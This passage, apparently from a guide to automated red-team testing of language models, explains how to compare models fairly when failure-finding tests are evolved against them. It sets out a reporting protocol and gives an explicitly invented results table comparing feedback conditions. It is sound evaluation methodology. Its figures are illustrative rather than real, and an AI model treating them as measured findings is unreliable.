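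With the same pool, a tester could evolve one set of questions with three of the models and test the other three on it, then swap the groups. Every model would then have a score on questions it hadn't helped to select. The scores can be compared fairly within each group of three, but not between the groups, because the groups face different questions. To compare all the models on one set, the tester needs a separate pool used only to select the questions. Even then, a model related to one in the selecting pool may be at a disadvantage.

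Bowman and Dahl suggest another approach, which they call an adversarial competition. The tester searches for failures in each model separately and compares how hard they are to find, rather than scoring all the models on one set of failures. This treats the models equally because each is the target of its own search. If the same budget finds 80 valid failures in one model and 20 in another, the second model is harder to beat with that generator. The result still depends on the generator, which may find some models' weaknesses more easily than others'.

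### A protocol for reporting results

These controls fit together in the following order.

1. Before the search starts, write down the budget, the stopping rule and the comparison that will decide whether it worked. When the search ends, freeze the tests.
2. Audit the frozen tests with at least one reference answer or judge that the search didn't use. Check all the recorded failures and a sample of the passes, and don't replace any test that the audit removes.
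3. Run the surviving tests about ten more times each with fresh answers. Report how often the target fails each one, leaving out the answers that led to its selection.
4. Repeat the whole procedure at the same total cost without feedback, and again with scrambled feedback. If the budget allows, run each version several times from different starting points.
5. Run the audited tests from all the versions on held-out models from other families.
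6. Report the number of valid, repeatable failures per dollar, along with how varied and how realistic they are.

The audit has to treat the controls the same way as the loop. If reviewers check only the closed-loop failures, they will remove faults from only one side of the comparison. Reviewers also shouldn't know which version produced a test.

The number of tests limits how small a difference the comparison can detect. With 50 tests in each version and failure rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points. Ranking strong models on ordinary tests takes many more examples. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Harder tests can therefore save a lot of money, if they are valid and don't favour one of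 the models.

This invented report compares three versions, each with a $500 budget that covered checking. A failure counts as repeatable if the target fails the test at least twice in ten fresh attempts.

| | Real feedback | Scrambled feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Recorded failures | 300 | 130 | 195 |
| Valid failures | 180 | 100 | 150 |
| Valid and repeatable failures | 120 | 50 | 75 |
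| Valid and repeatable failures per $100 | 24 | 10 | 15 |
| Distinct causes | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| Tests that reviewers mistook for real requests | 10% | 30% | 30% |

The raw failure rate is 30% with real feedback and 13% without feedback, a ratio of 2.3. The ratio falls to 1.6 if we count only valid, repeatable failures per dollar, partly because the version without feedback uses shorter prompts and can therefore write more tests for the same money. Scrambled feedback produces no more of these failures per test than no feedback does, so the advantage comes from the information about the target in the real feedback. But the version with real feedback found only a third as many distinct causes, and its tests were less realistic. It would be better for collecting many examples of a few weaknesses, perhaps to check whether a new version of the model has fixed them, while the version without feedback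 would be better for a broad survey of what the model gets wrong.
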